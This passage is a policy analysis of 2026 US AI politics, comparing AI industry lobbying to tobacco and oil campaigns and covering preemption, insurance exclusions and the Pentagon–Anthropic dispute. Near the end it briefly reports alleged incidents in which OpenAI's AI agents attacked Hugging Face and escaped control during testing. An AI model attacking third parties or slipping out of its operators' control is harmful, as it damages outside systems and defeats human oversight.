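Polls do not settle how much AI mattered to voters. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. In another survey earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. Both findings can be true, because people who vote on prices may also call AI important when a pollster asks about it. The local ballot measures on data centers, nearly all of which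 went against the industry, are better evidence of opinion because voters were deciding directly about the industry.

The results show that AI money could not save candidates from a strong national swing, but not that it made anyone lose a seat or that Public First's money won any. Leading the Future's choices are better evidence of how it judged the public mood. Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races, while Leading the Future still had $34 million across its network. Campaign observers told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become, though spending on safe seats was also part of the Fairshake model from the start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

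### The attempt to override state laws

The AI industry's main demand is a limit on state AI laws. Attempts to pass one in Congress failed twice in 2025, with opposition from both parties. The White House then tried to limit those laws by executive action.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband program. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed both moves, arguing that a president cannot abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some federal money, but states can keep enforcing their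 laws unless a court or Congress stops them.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws such as Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the act before any court had ruled. The new law, which the governor signed on May 14, is based on giving people notice, and EPIC said it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although the timing alone does not prove it. If they did, the state gave in to an untested legal threat, as some employers had apparently done when the tobacco industry told them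 that rejecting smokers might violate disability law.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan looked for a compromise. Their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have required audits of leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

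Their FRONTIER Act is more specific. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. The tobacco industry's preemption laws set a ceiling instead. Under floor preemption, someone would have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. If Congress required a developer to publish its own risk report and a state required an outside audit instead, people could easily disagree about which rule protected the public more.

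As of early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a tougher law within months, with mandatory testing and less preemption. The president would still have to sign it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but expects state laws to keep differing.

### The case for one national rule

The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow AI development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Jenkins that a national framework could protect people and still encourage innovation, and that doing both would be difficult "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". The network's supporters also say that regulation protects established companies. A large developer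 can afford lawyers in every state, while a small competitor may not be able to.

This is a better argument for AI than it was for tobacco. A city such as Beverly Hills could set its own rule on smoking in restaurants without much affecting other cities. An AI developer, however, trains a model once and offers it across the country. If New York requires a safety test before release, the developer will probably run it before releasing the model anywhere, so New York's legislature will have made a decision for people who cannot vote in its elections.

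The argument supports a national rule, but not suspending state laws before one exists. If they were suspended first, developers would face neither the state requirements nor a federal replacement. A federal minimum standard would fill that gap but leave much of the industry's original complaint unresolved, because stricter state laws could still differ from one another.

Public First opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which implies that it might accept preemption if the safeguards were strong. Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, says his group wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The two groups could therefore both support a national law but disagree about most of its provisions.

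### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Example from tobacco or oil | Evidence for AI | Use by the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User groups | National Smokers Alliance | Build American AI is an advocacy group, but not an organization of users | Partial |
| Compromise standards | Smoking sections and ventilation | Leading the Future backs a national framework with "guardrails" | Partial |
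| Preemption | State laws overriding city smoking bans | Campaign for a national override; right-to-compute laws at state level | Present, but no federal statute |
| Commissioned research | Restaurant revenue studies; Fischel's estimates for oil producers | The industry predicts that state laws will slow development, but who has paid for supporting studies is unclear | Unclear |
| Attacks on critics' funding | Energy Transfer's claim that Greenpeace invented stories to attract donations | OpenAI's subpoenas asking nonprofits about their donors | Present |
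| Election money | Tobacco companies' $18.9 million for Proposition 188 | $27.9 million in candidate spending by Leading the Future and its allies | Present |

An AI company could organize its users more easily than a cigarette company could. R.J. Reynolds had to send people out to collect smokers' names, whereas a chatbot company already has an account for each of its regular users and could ask them to oppose a bill within a day. Users might also defend a product they find useful with less ambivalence than smokers who wanted to quit.

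The compromise is only partial because Leading the Future has mostly offered a general promise of guardrails. Philip Morris gave restaurants a finished program, with signs and ventilation advice, that a city council could see working. The promise of guardrails is harder to judge until it specifies what developers must do and who can punish them if they don't.

Reports about super PACs also focus on spending on candidates, so the absence of commissioned research from election coverage is weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders don't have the access to AI companies' records that litigation gave them to tobacco companies' files.

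### Companies on both sides

Health groups led the opposition to Proposition 188, whereas the best-known donor to the side favoring stricter AI rules is itself a frontier AI company. Employees of OpenAI and Google have also given to Public First's super PAC, and current and former OpenAI staff support Guardrails Alliance. Tobacco companies sometimes disagreed too, as when Philip Morris International supported an indoor smoking ban in Europe, but the split in the AI industry is much larger and involves spending against the other side's candidates.

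Anthropic may have commercial as well as public-spirited motives for its spending, because rules that it already follows would cost it less than they would cost a rival. Molly White, the researcher behind Tech Influence Watch, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws. His account fits the broader pattern in which a movement's success provokes organized opposition, except that here a company subject to the rules helped the movement succeed.

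The split helps AI critics withstand an expensive campaign better than tobacco's critics could. It helps people who want to regulate AI more than people who want to exclude AI companies from finance or public life. Public First wants binding rules for frontier AI developers, but its largest known corporate donor is one of those developers, so the group is unlikely to tell banks or investors that developing frontier models is shameful.

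Guardrails Alliance comes closer to a delegitimization campaign, at least in elections. Its stated goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". It had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future's main committee, but stigmatizing election money can work on a small budget. A super PAC spends independently, so a candidate cannot simply return its help, and an opponent can attack the candidate for it, as Andrews did to Graham.

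## Whether states would protect AI companies from exclusion

Guardrails Alliance wants candidates to be embarrassed to take AI money, but few banks or investors seem reluctant to deal with AI companies. No major bank is publicly known to have refused to lend to a frontier AI company on moral grounds, and no large pension fund or university is publicly known to have sold shares in one for that reason. When Texas listed financial companies under its energy-boycott law, it could point to banks that had publicly left parts of the fossil fuel business. A state that copied the law for AI would have almost no companies to list.

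### How much exclusion AI companies face

Insurers have gone furthest toward exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the ordinary business cover for claims of injury or property damage. The clauses apply to any trained model that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer Berkley wrote its own clause and called it "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

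The insurance industry calls these clauses "exclusions", but they differ from the exclusion campaigners want. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer. Under the new clause, the shop's insurer does not have to pay. The shop loses some cover, but the company that built the chatbot may lose nothing. The insurer is also acting to avoid a risk it can't yet price, rather than because anyone has shamed it.

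The clauses could still hurt AI developers indirectly, because a business that can't insure a chatbot may decide not to buy one, or may ask the developer to accept the liability. Seven insurers account for over 60 percent of the filings to use such clauses, according to Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. It is unclear how many policies will contain them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were still deciding, and that the answer might not emerge until customers renewed their policies. The law firm Fenwick compares the clauses to insurers' earlier treatment of cyberattacks, which they first excluded from ordinary policies and then covered in special ones. If insurers treat AI the same way, they will end up selling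 more cover for it.

Consumer boycotts have a different weakness. Activists have urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, but anyone who cancels can switch to Claude or Gemini the same day. That punishes OpenAI and rewards its competitors, so it does little to stigmatize the whole industry.

Divesting from AI companies would be harder than divesting from tobacco was. Tobacco was a tiny part of a fund like Washington State's, whereas Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI and are among the largest holdings in a typical American index fund. A pension fund that sold all four would be making one of its biggest investment bets, and its trustees would have trouble justifying that as prudent.

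### Bans on AI and bans on data centers

Some politicians want to go beyond exclusion and ban part of the AI business. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so, which could arguably include models already on sale. The bill has not become law, and its level of support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

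Such a ban would also weaken most of the legal protections an AI company might claim. Right-to-compute laws protect computing for "lawful purposes" and the federal policy on fair banking protects lawful business, so a company whose main product Congress had outlawed could not invoke either.

Opposition to data centers is much stronger than opposition to AI companies, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Most local opponents object to the buildings' effects on their area. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would instead use the buildings to put pressure on the companies, by halting construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The distinction matters for predicting what states will do, because a governor can easily welcome AI companies while limiting data centers,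 or the reverse.

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The federal government has made the most serious attempt so far to get other businesses to avoid an AI company. Its target was Anthropic, which had insisted on limits on how its product could be used.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage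 or subvert military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which on its face included civilian work. The announcement reversed the approach of energy-boycott laws by threatening firms that kept dealing with a company instead of firms that refused to.

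More than a hundred business customers quickly asked Anthropic what would happen to them if they stayed with the company, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government did not rebut this estimate in court.

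The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. Lin called Hegseth's order to contractors a "secondary boycott", and government lawyers conceded that no law authorized it. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. A senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic about a possible contract on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". Federal agencies later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

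The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the other statute. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive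 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

Lin's ruling makes a distinction similar to the one in the energy-boycott cases. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes, but she objected to officials using the government's buying power to punish a company's speech and cut off its private customers.

### Five conditions that helped the oil industry

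AI companies have only some of the advantages that helped energy-boycott laws spread. The energy industry was concentrated in friendly states, opinion on climate policy divided along party lines, and large financial firms had published policies that officials could punish them for. Legislators also had a text to copy, and few voters noticed the costs.

Texas legislators were protecting one of their state's largest industries. The best-known AI developers have their headquarters in California, but that state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit concerns a July incident in which about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only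 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, but he is not trying to close the company. The civil penalties alone might be small, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. They would total about $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, though it could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled its customers. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

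Data centers are closer to the oil industry in their geography. Texas and Virginia have large clusters, and local governments there may come to depend on their property taxes. But a finished data center employs few people relative to its cost, so it creates fewer loyal voters than an oil field.

Republican legislatures passed most of the energy-boycott laws, and Republican voters could see climate finance as the other party's project. Worry about AI is shared more evenly between the parties. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both oppose data centers.

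A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still dislike a bank that refuses a lawful customer, so such polls do not show that people want banks to shun AI companies. But officials who defended AI companies against "discrimination" would be less sure of support from their own party's voters than Texas officials were when they defended oil.

The behavior of Republican attorneys general is better evidence than polls. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed what his office called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). He accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its risks. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Uthmeier also wants to hold OpenAI's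 chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack. Alabama had already joined other states in demanding that the company stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama also joined the antitrust suit against the big three asset managers over coal, so an official can evidently defend coal companies from investors and investigate an AI company in the same term. Marshall still said that states should protect consumers without losing innovation or American competitiveness, which leaves him room to oppose an outright boycott.

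State officials of both parties have also defended their power to regulate AI. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). This bipartisan agreement could change if the parties' leaders take opposite sides. Trump has tried to limit state AI laws, while many Democrats in Congress want stricter federal ones, and voters sometimes adopt their leaders' positions.

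To protect AI companies from exclusion, states would need someone to punish. Banks had published coal policies and joined climate alliances, but no comparable alliance has pledged to avoid frontier AI. The nearest equivalent is the insurers that use the new AI clauses, but they have an obvious defense. Texas exempts actions with an "ordinary business purpose", and it is normal for insurers to refuse to cover a risk that nobody can yet estimate.

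States that wanted to protect AI companies would have a text to copy. ALEC's rejected boycott bill already has a space for additional industries, so adding AI would take one line. Some states may not need to add anything, because their fair-access laws already stop banks from turning customers away for reasons other than financial risk.

Florida's fair-access law, section 655.0323 of the state's statutes, requires a bank to judge each customer on risks particular to that customer. It also lists grounds on which a bank may not refuse service, several of which protect particular businesses, including firearms, fossil fuels, timber, mining and agriculture. The list doesn't name AI or data centers. But the law also forbids refusal on any ground that is not quantitative, impartial and based on risk, including any such ground related to a customer's "business sector".

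That general clause probably already protects AI developers and data center builders. A bank that refused every frontier AI company because it considered superintelligence immoral would struggle to defend the policy. It could legally decline to lend $2 billion for a data center because the only tenant might not pay the rent. The case would be less clear if the bank feared that a developer's AI agents would attack someone and expose the developer to ruinous lawsuits. That is a financial risk, but the bank would need figures to support it.

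The law would give AI companies limited protection. It governs banks and similar lenders, so it would not stop an insurer from adding an AI clause or a pension fund from selling shares. National banks could argue that federal law overrides it. Enforcement is also up to public officials. A violation counts as a breach of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which Attorney General Uthmeier is using against OpenAI. If a bank dropped OpenAI, the company would depend on Uthmeier for help, though he calls it a danger to the public.

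A law that barred banks from government business for shunning AI would cost voters money in the same way as the Texas law, through slightly higher interest on city bonds. Few voters would notice that cost, but many connect AI with their electricity bills, which they do notice. An oil-state treasurer could say that a boycott threatened local jobs and cheap fuel, while a treasurer protecting data centers would be helping an industry that many residents blame, fairly or not, for higher electricity prices.

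### Protection without public support

National security could make most of these conditions irrelevant. Restricted lists depend on elected officials who expect credit for them, but a president can protect a military supplier without the approval of voters or state legislatures.

The Anthropic dispute shows how much the government wants frontier models. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened the company, and the Defense Production Act is a tool for obtaining things the military believes it needs. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before treating it as a threat. Agencies were still interested in Mythos after the president ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products.

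The government could also replace a missing service instead of punishing whoever withdrew it. The Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers' and offer loans or purchase commitments to expand production. If banks stopped lending to AI developers, it could make the loans itself. Nuclear power provides a precedent for insurance. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress limited operators' liability and promised public money above what insurers would pay. This could work even if nuclear companies were unpopular, as long as officials believed the country needed reactors.

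The best objection is that the military needs the technology more than it needs any one company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors". The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or limit critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. On that view, the government should protect suppliers that accept its terms and replace those that don't.

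A campaign that came close to cutting every frontier AI developer off from banks would face more federal resistance than one that damaged a single firm. If banks abandoned only OpenAI, the Pentagon could buy from Google. If they abandoned every frontier developer, the Pentagon would have no other vendor, and the government would have good reason to step in.

### What might happen next

The forecasts below are inferences from the tobacco, oil and Anthropic cases. No study has tested them.

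| If this happens | Likely response | What would be visible | Evidence against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large bank announces that it will not serve frontier AI developers | Action under federal fair-banking policy or a state fair-access law, before any new restricted list | A regulator or attorney general cites the bank's AI policy | Officials take no action for a year, or a state lists the bank first |
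| AI clauses leave many businesses unable to buy affordable cover | Special AI policies, then proposals for public backing if insurers will not sell enough | New AI policies at renewal; a bill to share large losses | A state bars insurers from public contracts for using the clauses |
| Local bans block most large data center projects in a state that wants them | A state law overriding local bans | A bill that moves approval from councils to a state agency | Legislatures in such states pass moratoriums of their own |
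| Lenders or suppliers abandon several frontier developers at once | Federal loans, purchases or orders under the Defense Production Act | An official finding that AI development is essential to defense | The government lets a developer that the military relies on fail |

The insurance forecast is the most likely to be right, because insurers profit from selling cover and have already done the same with cyberattacks. The bank forecast depends on who is in office. Trump's regulators would probably object to a bank policy of excluding AI companies, but a later administration could withdraw the federal order, and an attorney general suing an AI company might ignore that company's complaint.

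The data center forecast is the most open to doubt. Preemption suited tobacco companies because they had more influence over state legislatures than over local governments, but data center opponents have been winning at both levels. A state that had come to rely on data center tax revenue might still override its cities, but it would be acting against voters who had recently shown their opposition.
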